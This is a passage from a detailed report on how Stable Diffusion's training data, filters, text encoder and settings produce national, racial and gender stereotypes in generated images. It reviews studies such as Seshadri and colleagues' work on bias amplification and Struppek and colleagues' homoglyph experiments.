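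Foreign photographers may take much the same kinds of pictures as local ones. Crowdworkers labelled photographs from four African and four European countries, and 78% of the African pictures and 79% of the European ones were outdoors, while 90% of both showed public places. The African pictures didn't come mainly from the poorest areas either, and in most countries the largest number came from places of middling wealth by local standards. This is some evidence against the idea that visitors only photograph poverty. But the labels don't distinguish a shopping street from a slum, since both are outdoors and public, and a picture taken in an average neighbourhood can still show a beggar.

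The similarity between the continents helps to explain why naming a country in *GeoDiv* produced pictures of cooking pots and bags outdoors, whichever country it was. People seem to name countries mostly in captions of outdoor scenes, and they rarely name any place in captions of kitchens. A model trained on such captions would learn to associate both "in Nigeria" and "in Norway" with outdoor scenes. The kind of scene would then depend on the country's reputation and on which photographs people publish.

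People usually write captions to tell readers what they don't already know. Someone in Lagos who posts a picture of a new kitchen has no reason to write "in Nigeria", since friends know where it is. A visitor who posts a picture of a village has a reason to name the country, and so does a foreign newspaper reporting a flood. The pictures labeled "Nigeria" in the training data may therefore be less typical of the country than pictures taken there overall. Nobody has measured this effect directly, but it is consistent with the high share of kitchen captions without a place.

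Some local captions name a place but not its country. One LAION caption for a Nigerian road is the headline "How Calabar-Odukpani Road Dualization Caused Five Accidents Within A Week". Gemini can infer that Calabar is in Nigeria, so the picture counts as Nigerian. But it will influence the images generated from the prompt "a road in Nigeria" only to the extent that Stable Diffusion's text encoder has also connected Calabar with Nigeria. The count therefore probably overstates how many pictures effectively represent a country.

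Some country names have other meanings. Chad, for example, is also a common American first name. Of the pictures with a known location that Flickr returned for "Chad", more than half were from the United States and only 5% were from Chad.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, had CLIP match images of people to either "a photo of a person" or a label that named a race or ethnicity. CLIP matched 47.9% of White people to "person", but no more than 5% of any other group tested. This pattern would result if caption writers mentioned ethnicity mainly when someone isn't White. That habit would also explain why Luccioni and colleagues got much the same portraits whether they wrote "White" or left the ethnicity out.

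### What the filters remove

LAION started with about 50 billion pairs of images and captions and used CLIP to discard most of them. It kept a pair with an English caption only if the image and caption had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of filter, set to keep the best-matching 30%, on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp1B.

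The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions. English made up 35.5% of the unfiltered captions, so its share after filtering must have been about 57%. Pictures from websites with Western country domains passed more often than those from non-Western ones, and pictures from British and American news sites passed more often than those from news sites elsewhere. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification because groups that are already scarce lose a larger share of their pictures.

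Captions may explain why the filter disadvantages non-Western countries. CLIP learned from English captions, so it is better at matching them to images, and websites in some countries may describe their pictures more accurately. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the disadvantage was smaller and didn't always appear. That result is more relevant to the early Stable Diffusion versions, which learned mostly from English captions.

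Among about 5,500 pictures with a single face, the filter dropped Asian faces most often, followed by White, Latino and Black ones, so it doesn't consistently favour White faces either. Hong and colleagues used CLIP itself to sort the faces, so some may be in the wrong group. White faces made up two thirds of the pictures before filtering and were still a majority afterwards.

Stock-photo websites had by far the highest pass rate of any category. This could favour stereotypes, because sellers want their pictures to be found by buyers searching for a typical scene. Hong and colleagues didn't test this for countries, but they found a similar effect for gender. Captions with "technology" in them were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men than if they mentioned women.

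*No Filter* (2024) found that training image-recognition models on English captions alone made them worse at recognising household objects in Dollar Street, especially those from poor and non-Western homes. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated non-English captions into English and used those for training. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa. The image-caption pairs that an English filter discards evidently contain useful information about how ordinary objects look in Africa. However, a model could get better at recognising an African stove and still draw a stereotyped one.

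The last filter was for beauty. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion finished its training on pictures that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that works on CLIP embeddings, had given a score of at least 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, used the predictor to score 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. These are some of the departments:

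| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

At a cutoff score of 5, more than half of the European paintings would pass and more than half of the African, ancient American and Oceanian works would fail. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. Yet Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all, European sculpture does about as badly as African art, and sixty Japanese woodblock prints scored at least 6.5. Much of the difference must come from the predictor's preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects.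 The researchers would need to compare works of the same kind, such as African and European portraits, to isolate a bias against a culture.

The results for captions are also mixed. Pictures whose captions mentioned Muslims, Jews or Latinos were less likely than expected by chance to score 6.5 or more. But pictures whose captions mentioned Asian or African people did better than those whose captions mentioned Europeans. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this could be because captions seldom mention that someone is White.

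The predictor's scores could affect which settings appear more than which countries do. It gives high scores to landscapes, city views and portraits and low scores to pictures of objects, so a dramatic view of a savannah would be more likely to stay in the training data than a snapshot of a parked car in Nairobi. The ratings used to train the predictor came largely from members of an English-language photography contest website, who voted between 2002 and 2012, and from AI enthusiasts who mostly lived in the United States and Europe. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose its mix of training data by his "subjective taste".

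### What CLIP associates with "American"

CLIP can also bring in associations from its own training data, which OpenAI has never released. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for the association between being American and being White that psychologists had already found in people. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States and reported their own race or ethnicity.

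For each portrait $w$, the researchers calculated how much closer its embedding was to a set of words $A$ ("we", "our", "us") than to a set $B$ ("they", "their", "others"):

$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

They then compared two groups of portraits, $X$ and $Y$, by dividing the difference between their averages by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

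$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

CLIP associated "we" words more strongly with White people than with Asian people ($d = 0.46$) or Latino people ($d = 0.45$), but not more strongly than with Black people ($d = -0.01$). By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. CLIP also associated "someone who is patriotic" more with White people than with any of the other three groups.

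The effect was much stronger when another model, BLIP, was asked whether the person was an American. It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. In a third test, an image generator altered each portrait step by step until CLIP scored it as a better match for "an American person". Skin became lighter for every group, and Black people's foreheads were 35% brighter after 80 steps. The generator was trained on WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art, which may have contributed to the change.

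These results don't automatically apply to Stable Diffusion. Wolfe and Caliskan tested a smaller version of CLIP than the one in Stable Diffusion 1, and measured how well CLIP's text and image halves match. Stable Diffusion uses only the text half, and its denoising network had to learn from LAION's pictures how to depict an "American" embedding.

CLIP may have had more influence as a filter. If it scores "American" as a poor match for an Asian face, a correctly captioned photograph of an Asian American is more likely to fall below LAION's similarity cutoff of 0.28. The same could happen to a picture of a Nigerian mansion if CLIP associates Nigeria with humbler homes. The filter would then have removed some of the pictures that contradict the stereotype. The audit by Hong and colleagues didn't cover these combinations, but anyone with unfiltered image-caption pairs could test them.

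### Whether better data would be enough

The data have too few pictures of some countries, but Sourojit Ghosh told the University of Washington that the idea of solving the problem with "better" data "misses a lot of nuance". He gave the example of gender, saying that Stable Diffusion associates "person" with "man" largely because societies have used the two words interchangeably for generations.

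His point applies to countries too, if captions and photographs follow the same habits everywhere. Ten times as many pictures of Nigeria from the same visitors and newspapers would make the model better at drawing what they show. His colleague Aylin Caliskan made the related point that data on such groups are scarce and tend to be stereotypical. The argument holds against adding more of the same pictures, but is weaker against collecting different ones, as GeoDE did by paying residents to photograph their own surroundings. Flickr's African photographs also weren't obviously worse than its European ones on the few features that Naggita and colleagues checked.

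Taylor and colleagues argue that including more of a community's pictures in training data can harm that community, because image generators also produce deepfakes and take work from artists, many of whom never agreed to have their work used for training. Generated pictures of a country could become more accurate while its photographers lose paid work.

Caliskan also warned that generated pictures spread online and end up in the training data of later models, where they could reinforce the original stereotype. The training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 already include generated pictures, though Stability AI describes the data only as a "wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Its developers may have chosen the synthetic pictures carefully, but nobody outside the company can check which countries they show. The findings about LAION therefore describe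 the training data of versions 1 and 2 much better than those of the models people use now. The three English collections share 12 of their 15 most frequent countries, so a newer collection from the English-language web would probably show a similar mix of countries unless its makers had worked to change it.

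## Experiments on whether the model exaggerates its training data

To test whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates what it learned, researchers have to measure the same feature in the training pictures and in the generated ones. Counting the countries in LAION's captions can't show this. Neither can Bianchi and colleagues' comparison for software developers, because it sets the share who are white in generated pictures (99%) against the share in labour statistics (56%). The most careful comparisons with the training data concern gender, and only one study has compared the training and generated pictures country by country.

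### Gender and jobs in LAION

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and randomly sampled 500 LAION pictures whose captions named the job. They kept only pictures with a single face and used CLIP to classify it as male or female, leaving out uncertain cases.

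If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

is the amplification in percentage points. In the paper's example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated pictures. The amplification is therefore 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, version 1.4 averaged 12.57 points, which looks like clear evidence that the model exaggerates.

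But the captions in the training data differ from the prompts. About 60% of the captions state the person's gender, and people mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, so the fairest comparison is with captions that don't either. For engineers, the training pictures with such captions show 10% women, the same share that the model generated, so this comparison shows no amplification.

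The captions also use job titles in more ways than the prompts do. In LAION, a "president" may run a company or a basketball team, while the model mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each job that most resembled the prompt. The average amplification fell each time they matched the captions more closely:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
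|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About a third of the original amplification remains in the last row, and the amount depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In version 1.4 it is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remaining amplification is too large to be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that subtler differences between captions and prompts may account for it, but a model that exaggerates its training data would produce the same result.

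Finally, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, generating ten pictures for each. The average amplification in version 1.4 was 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. Both figures are small, though larger than chance would explain, and the researchers conclude that the model nearly matches its training data when given the same text.

This last test could still miss some exaggeration, because it averages over hundreds of captions. Suppose training pictures with one kind of caption show 70% men and those with another show 30%. If a model pushed these shares to 90% and 10%, somebody who used the same prompt a hundred times would notice the exaggeration, but the average would stay at 50%.

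Part of the dispute is about which training pictures to count. When a user types "engineer", 10% of the people the model produces are women, compared with 25% in its training pictures of engineers, so the output is more skewed than the data as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues explain that this can happen even if the network reproduces its data accurately, because it has learned that a caption without gender words usually goes with a picture of a man. They suggest rewriting the captions to look more like the prompts people use.

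Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested the link between data and output for many more words. They used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, which is older and smaller than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, though they expected the contents to be similar. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in LAION-400M with the share in about 100 generated pictures. The correlation was 0.80 for both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, so a straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between words.

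The skew in the pictures is evidently closely related to the skew in the data, but a correlation can't show whether the model exaggerates it. If Stable Diffusion doubled every departure from 50%, the points would still lie on a straight line, but a steeper one. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few pictures combined the words with people who weren't White.

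Their labels do show that some familiar stereotypes were already in the data. Pictures with crime words in their captions showed people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected, and Black people about one and a half times as often. The topics most distinctive of Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, and those of Black women included poverty and hunger. Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of war for "Iraqi" and malnutrition for "Ethiopian" could therefore plausibly stem from this kind of data. But a topic can be distinctive of a group and still rare. If weapons appear in 2% of one group's pictures and 0.2% of everyone else's, they will rank high among that group's distinctive topics, but a model that shows weapons in half its pictures of that group is still exaggerating.

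### What the test would need for nationality

No published study appears to have run Seshadri and colleagues' test for nationality. In their test, the prompt names a job and the outcome is the person's gender. For nationality, the prompt would name the group, and the outcome would be something in the setting, such as the walls of a house or the surface of a road. For Ethiopian houses, the test would take these steps:

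1. Find the LAION captions that mention a house in Ethiopia, and discard the pictures in which no house is visible.
2. Generate several hundred pictures from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a house in Ethiopia".
3. Record the wall material in both sets, using the same people or the same program for each.
4. Repeat the comparison using only captions that resemble the prompt and don't describe the walls or the kind of house.
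5. Generate pictures from the training captions themselves and compare those too.
6. Do the same for other countries, including the United States.

The formula would have to change, because 50% is a neutral share for women but not for mud walls. If 10% of the training pictures and 40% of the generated ones showed mud walls, Seshadri and colleagues' formula would give |40 − 50| − |10 − 50| = −30, so a fourfold increase in mud walls would count as a reduction in bias. The plain difference, $G - T$, correctly gives 30 points.

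The fourth step matters for the same reason that removing gender words did. Suppose half of the captions describe the house, for example as a "luxury villa", and 20% of their pictures show mud walls. The other half say only that the house is in Ethiopia, and 80% of their pictures show mud walls. Mud walls then appear in 50% of all the pictures. A model that drew them 80% of the time would seem to exaggerate by 30 points, even though it matched the pictures whose captions are most like the prompt.

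The last step would test whether the model exaggerates in general or only for particular countries. If 60% of the American houses in the training data were wooden and the model also exaggerated that share, to 90%, the cause would be a tendency to exaggerate whatever is typical. If it exaggerated only for Ethiopia, researchers would have to look for a cause specific to that word or to the training pictures of that country.

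LAION may not have enough pictures for every country. *Where Do Images Come From?* measured the variety of an object's pictures only for countries with more than 100 of them. With 100 pictures, a measured share of 50% could be off by about 10 points, and using only pictures whose captions match the prompt would leave even fewer. The test could still detect a jump from 50% to 90%. It would also show whether LAION had any pictures captioned as African mansions, which Bianchi and colleagues' Google Images search could not show.

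### Training pictures and generated pictures of the same country

The last part of *Where Do Images Come From?*, by a team that included Seshadri, comes closest to this test. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on the English part of LAION, to generate 250 pictures for each combination of object and country, with prompts of the form "photo of a house in Ethiopia". They compared these with LAION's pictures of the same object in the same country. To keep the comparison reasonably fair, they used only training pictures with captions of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

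On average, the training pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones by the Vendi score. The researchers also measured precision, as Hall and colleagues had done with GeoDE, and recall. Recall resembles coverage, but the balls are around the generated pictures instead of the real ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real pictures inside at least one generated picture's ball}}{\text{all real pictures}}$$

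Precision was moderate to high across countries and continents, while recall was close to zero. The generated pictures mostly looked like some of the training pictures from the same country, but they left out nearly all the variety in that set.

A recall near zero may be less serious than it sounds, because the size of each ball depends on how far a generated picture is from its nearest generated neighbours. If the generated pictures are very alike, the balls are tiny, and a training picture of much the same house can fall outside all of them. Low variety therefore lowers recall by itself, so the two results are not independent evidence. Coverage would have been a useful check, because its balls are around the real pictures and don't shrink when the generated pictures are alike.

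The researchers offer a less worrying explanation for the loss of variety: the generated pictures are often close-ups, while photographs from the web show objects in many contexts. A close-up of a car leaves out most of the street, which reduces variety without stereotyping the country. They also acknowledge that training captions may contain more detail than "photo of a car in India", which could account for some of the gap in recall, though they suspect a more fundamental problem.

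Both explanations can be tested. Cropping the training pictures to the object, or scoring objects and backgrounds separately as Sureddy and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference comes from close-ups. Using the training captions as prompts would show how much comes from the missing detail. For gender, using the captions removed nearly all of the amplification.

The choice of training pictures may also affect the comparison. Version 1.3 finished its training on pictures that LAION's predictor had scored as attractive, but the comparison used a sample of the whole English collection. If the attractive pictures of a country are less varied than the rest, LAION's selection removed some of the variety, and the model is closer to its final training pictures than the figure of 2.7 suggests.

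Even a real loss of variety isn't necessarily amplification, because a model could repeat a few mud-walled houses and a few brick ones while keeping each type's share the same as in the training data. The paper's most direct sign of a skew is a set of example pictures of cars. Those generated for India tend to look old and dilapidated, while LAION's pictures of Indian cars are much more varied. The researchers saw much less of this problem for the United States. Exaggeration would produce this difference, but the researchers didn't count the dilapidated cars in either set.

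### The guidance scale and other settings

The user's settings can also skew the pictures, and the guidance scale is the most obvious suspect. A common simplification treats guidance as raising the odds of whatever the prompt makes more likely. If $O_\varnothing$ is the odds of some feature with an empty prompt and $O_c$ is the odds with the prompt at a scale of 1, then at scale $s$

$$O_s = O_\varnothing \left(\frac{O_c}{O_\varnothing}\right)^{s}$$

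As an invented example, suppose turbans appear in 0.1% of all pictures and 5% of those for "an Iranian person". At a guidance scale of 2, the formula gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, so guidance would raise the share of pictures with a turban from 5% to 73%. It wouldn't change the share for a feature that is equally common with and without the prompt.

Real models don't follow this formula exactly, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, it predicts turbans on virtually all images of Iranians, but Dehdashtian and colleagues found nothing so extreme.

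Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured the effect in small models whose training data they controlled. One training set contained handwritten digits, each usually on its own background colour. Another contained faces, in which almost all the young people were women and almost all the old people were men. The researchers then changed only the settings, not the trained network, and counted how often the usual pairing appeared.

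The same network produced the pairing less often than it appeared in the training images when guidance was low and denoising steps were few, and more often when guidance was high, so the settings determined whether it reduced or amplified the bias in its data. The evidence is unusually clean because the researchers knew the pairing's exact share of the training data and had no captions to match.

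The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 denoising steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The researchers kept hundreds or thousands of pictures at each setting, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. A score predicting how much people would like the pictures stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising.

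Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps causes early numerical errors, which push some pictures away from the typical result, and that later steps refine the details. However, in the digit experiments, the number of steps mattered only when the software added fresh random noise along the way, whereas in Stable Diffusion it mattered without added noise. The two effects may therefore have different causes.

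The Stable Diffusion test has no LAION baseline because the researchers considered the caption matching used by Seshadri and colleagues too complex to repeat. The results therefore show that the skew can change without retraining, but not whether 94.9% or 98.7% is closer to the training data. The paper's guidance results come only from the small models, and no experiment included nationality.

Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) did include places in their prompts in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, with 162 prompts such as "car in Africa", covering 27 objects and six regions. They made 180 pictures for each prompt at each setting and compared them with photographs from GeoDE. They varied the guidance scale for the models that allow it.

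In every region, the settings that gave the most realistic pictures also gave the least varied ones, and the gaps between regions grew as realism increased. Astolfi and colleagues infer that aiming for realism might make stereotypes worse, though they measured variety rather than counting stereotyped features. SDXL narrowed the gap between Africa and Europe in variety and in how reliably the requested object appeared, but much of that improvement was lost in SDXL Turbo.

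In a separate test with ordinary captions, raising the guidance scale from about 1 to 3 improved the match between pictures and text the most. Above 7.5, realism mostly stopped improving. Users who want more variety could therefore try a scale somewhat below the default without losing much. Generating many pictures and keeping the ones CLIP scored as the best match also reduced variety, although less than guidance did. A website that shows users only its highest-scoring pictures could therefore narrow the range without any change to the model.

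GeoDE isn't Stable Diffusion's training data, so these results don't show whether guidance exaggerates what LAION contains. A simple experiment would be to generate a few hundred images of Ethiopian houses at guidance scales of 1, 3 and 7.5 and count how many have mud walls. If the share rises steeply with the scale, guidance is responsible for part of the stereotype. If the share is already high at a scale of 1, the network must have learned the stereotype, from the data or otherwise.

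### The text encoder and the depth of the network

The text encoder can add a skew that the training pictures don't have. *Bias Begets Bias* trained a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general. In the prompt embeddings, "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" was closer to "man", while "person" was about equally close to both. The trained model drew mostly women as nurses, mostly men as philosophers, and about equal numbers of women and men for "person".

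The paper also proves a limit on how different the results of two prompts can be. If $e(b)$ is the embedding of a plain prompt and $e(a+b)$ the embedding of the same prompt with an extra word, then

$$\text{TV}(p_b, p_{a+b}) \le L\sqrt{T}\,\lVert e(b) - e(a+b) \rVert$$

The left side is the total variation distance between the two sets of possible pictures, which is 0 when they are identical. $T$ is the length of the denoising process, and $L$ limits how much the network's output can change when the embedding changes. If an encoder gave "an Ethiopian house" and "a poor Ethiopian house" almost the same embedding, the model would produce almost the same houses for both, regardless of its training pictures.

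The theorem requires the embeddings to be extremely close, as the researchers admit, and nobody has shown that nationality words meet this condition. The experiment is more persuasive, but its results are about gender. They show that balancing the training pictures might not be enough if the text encoder stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues' comparison couldn't separate the text encoder's effect from other causes, because CLIP's training data aren't public.

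Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, looked for the cause in the denoising network. They trained models of different depths on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 41.68% of the people are men. These models take no prompt and simply generate faces, so neither guidance nor captions could affect the outcome. Each model produced 10,000 pictures:

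| Encoding blocks in the network | Men in the generated pictures | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 22.91 |
| 2, but with more parameters | 40.85% | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 29.12 |

The shallowest model came close to the real share of men, while the deepest fell almost 13 points short. Depth seems to matter rather than size, because the model in the second row has about as many parameters as the one with six blocks, yet its share of men is nearly right. The researchers found the same pattern in models trained on uneven mixtures of handwritten sixes and nines.

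Hakemi and colleagues explain this by arguing that a deeper network blends more of its training pictures together, and that the blend favours the larger group. They compare the network to a program that classifies something by its nearest neighbours. If the program uses three neighbours, a rare type may be among them, but if it uses three hundred, the common type will nearly always be in the majority.

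This theory doesn't fit the nationality results well. The deeper models produced more varied pictures as well as more skewed ones, whereas the audits of countries found too little variety. The theory also predicts that common features will become more common. If only a small share of LAION's pictures of Iranians show turbans, greater depth should make turbans rarer, while guidance should make them more common. Counting turbans in those training pictures would help show which mechanism matters more. Hakemi and colleagues used models with no text input, so they couldn't test nationality words.

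### Training on generated pictures

If Stable Diffusion exaggerates even slightly, later models that learn from its pictures could exaggerate more. A simple calculation shows what this would depend on. Suppose that real pictures of a country's houses show mud walls in a share $p_0$ of cases, and that each new model adds $\delta$ percentage points to whatever share is in its training data. If a fraction $\alpha$ of that data always comes from the previous model, the share in the data eventually settles at

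$$p = p_0 + \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\delta$ at 10 points, the share rises by 2.5 points if a fifth of the pictures are generated, and by 40 points if four fifths are. If $\delta$ is zero, the share never changes. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) similarly finds, in a more general mathematical setting, that the process is more stable when a model's bias matches that of its training data and when more of the new data comes from people. The dispute over amplification therefore also matters for future models.

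In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) took two collections of captioned photographs, the larger with about 2.8 million pictures, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a replacement for each picture from its caption. They then trained new models on versions of the collections with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the pictures replaced. The new models were versions of CLIP and captioning programs, not image generators.

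In one image-search test, as the share of generated pictures rose, the new CLIP models' gap between men and women shrank, the gap between age groups grew, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the CLIP tests showed no clear trend.

ClipCap, a captioning program, showed the clearest increase for skin tone. The researchers hid words that directly described identity, measured how well a classifier could still guess a person's skin tone from the caption, and subtracted its score on captions written by people. The difference rose from 1.1 with only real photographs to 3.1 with only generated pictures. But it was only 2.0 with 80% generated pictures, and caption quality also dropped sharply between 80% and 100%. For a second captioning program, the difference was 2.2 both with only real photographs and with only generated pictures.

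Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photographs were already so unbalanced that the replacements made little difference. In one set of labelled pictures, people with lighter skin outnumbered those with darker skin by about ten to one, and there were 2,231 White people but only 16 Middle Eastern people. They also noticed that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which may have kept the new models from learning about gender and age. Newer generators draw faces better, so their images may not prevent this.

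Chen and colleagues' method also made amplification less likely. They generated each picture from the caption of a real photograph, and Seshadri and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion hardly exaggerates gender imbalances when prompted with training captions. People who post generated pictures online often write their own prompts, which may be much shorter. Pictures generated from prompts such as "a house in Nigeria" would be closer to what future collections will contain. Chen and colleagues also replaced the pictures only once, so they couldn't see whether small changes build up from one model to the next.

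*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examined repeated retraining, but with language models and short biographies. The gaps between demographic groups widened early, even while standard performance measures stayed fairly stable or improved. They widened most when each model learned from its own output. No comparable experiment appears to have retrained an image generator on its own pictures of different countries and measured how the houses, roads or clothes changed.

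## Tests of other wordings, other languages and automatic prompt rewriting

Stable Diffusion users can't change its training pictures, but they can change a prompt's wording, language or alphabet. Researchers have tested all three. Because the trained model stays the same, these tests help show which part of the text produces a stereotype. Other researchers have altered the model itself to try to weaken the stereotypes without making the pictures worse.

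### "European bag" and "bag in Europe"

Having found that most of the regional differences lay in the backgrounds, Sureddy and colleagues tried a simple change of wording. They replaced prompts such as "bag in Europe" with "European bag" and repeated their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Measure | "Bag in Europe" | "European bag" |
|---|---|---|
| Background coverage, average | 0.383 | 0.461 |
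| Background coverage, worst region | 0.278 | 0.423 |
| Background precision, average | 0.481 | 0.466 |
| Object coverage, worst region | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Object precision, average | 0.617 | 0.665 |

With the new wording, background coverage rose by 20% on average, and the lowest regional score rose by 52%, to 0.423. Africa had the lowest score with the old wording, so its coverage rose by at least 52%. Backgrounds became slightly less realistic on average, while objects became more realistic.

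This is probably because "in Europe" can mean that the image should show the place, while "European" or "African" before "bag" describes only the bag, which could lie in front of a plain wall.

This also suggests why an adjective didn't prevent the stereotypes in Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of "an Ethiopian man" with his house. The house is part of the request, unlike the bag's background, and an Ethiopian man's house is probably in Ethiopia, so the model still has to draw Ethiopian housing and draws its default. The adjective may have helped a little, since Bianchi and colleagues didn't try "a man in Ethiopia with his house" for comparison. Using an adjective didn't solve the problem for objects either, since more than half of the real backgrounds still had no generated counterpart.

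### Asking for "diverse cultures"

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, added "from diverse cultures" to prompts for a bride, a groom and a wedding. Annotators classed the pictures as Western or non-Western. If $w_k$ and $n_k$ are the numbers of each for prompt $k$, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k \lvert w_k - n_k \rvert}{\sum_k (w_k + n_k)}$$

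which is 0 for an even split and 1 when every prompt produces only one kind. The added phrase lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.92 to 0.33. For a single prompt, that would be a change from a 96–4 split to roughly 67–33. "From different cultures" lowered it only to 0.60. Adding the irrelevant phrase "if honesty is the best policy" left it at 0.92, so the effect didn't come simply from making the prompt longer.

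The score doesn't show direction, so 0.33 could mean that two thirds of the pictures were non-Western. Bansal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the captions of image collections that developers use for training. The word "culture" appeared with "Indian" 394 times and with "Chinese" 322 times, but with "Western" only 75 times. If LAION's captions are similar, "from diverse cultures" acts more like another identity descriptor, producing Indian and Chinese weddings, than a request for variety. Bianchi and colleagues had suspected something similar about the word "diverse".

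The phrase didn't reduce the number of wedding pictures that annotators considered good, but longer additions did reduce the number of good pictures. When the researchers asked for doctors and police officers and added that anyone could do the job "irrespective of their gender", the average number of good pictures per job fell from 8.5 to 3. They don't recommend such phrases as a practical remedy because the models respond to them unreliably.

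### Look-alike letters

The Latin "o" and the Greek omicron look nearly identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, put single letters like these into English prompts that named no country. When they replaced the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek alpha, DALL-E 2 generated cities with traditional Greek architecture. When they used the Scandinavian Å instead, it generated cities by the water.

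Stable Diffusion 1.5 reacted in much the same way, though sometimes less clearly. The Greek letter mainly changed the buildings in its pictures, the Korean one strongly affected the people, and the Arabic one affected people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing. An "o" with a dot below, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

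Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They took the difference between CLIP's embeddings of Latin and Korean letters and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. Stable Diffusion then drew Korean features, even though the prompt contained no Korean letters. They also measured how strongly CLIP associates the letters of five scripts with words for the matching cultures, and found conventionally large effect sizes, from 1.07 to 1.86. A version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages had no significant associations. Multilingual training is therefore a promising remedy, but the researchers tested only that encoder's embeddings, not pictures made with it.

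Retraining the original encoder did remove nearly all of the cultural shift. In 500 training steps, Struppek and colleagues taught it to treat five look-alike letters as a Latin "o". The pictures stayed about as realistic as before. Their distance from real photographs on a standard measure, where lower is better, rose from 17.05 to 17.22.

This repair was possible because a Greek omicron in an English sentence is clearly meant as a Latin "o", so the encoder could copy the Latin letter's embedding. "Ethiopian" has no neutral equivalent to copy, and removing everything the word adds to a picture would also remove any depiction of Ethiopia.

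### Prompts in other languages

*SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", tests whether generated images depend on a prompt's meaning or on the language it is written in. The researchers had native speakers translate prompts for people of 171 nationalities and other cultural identities into 13 languages. They gave the English and translated prompts to seven models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

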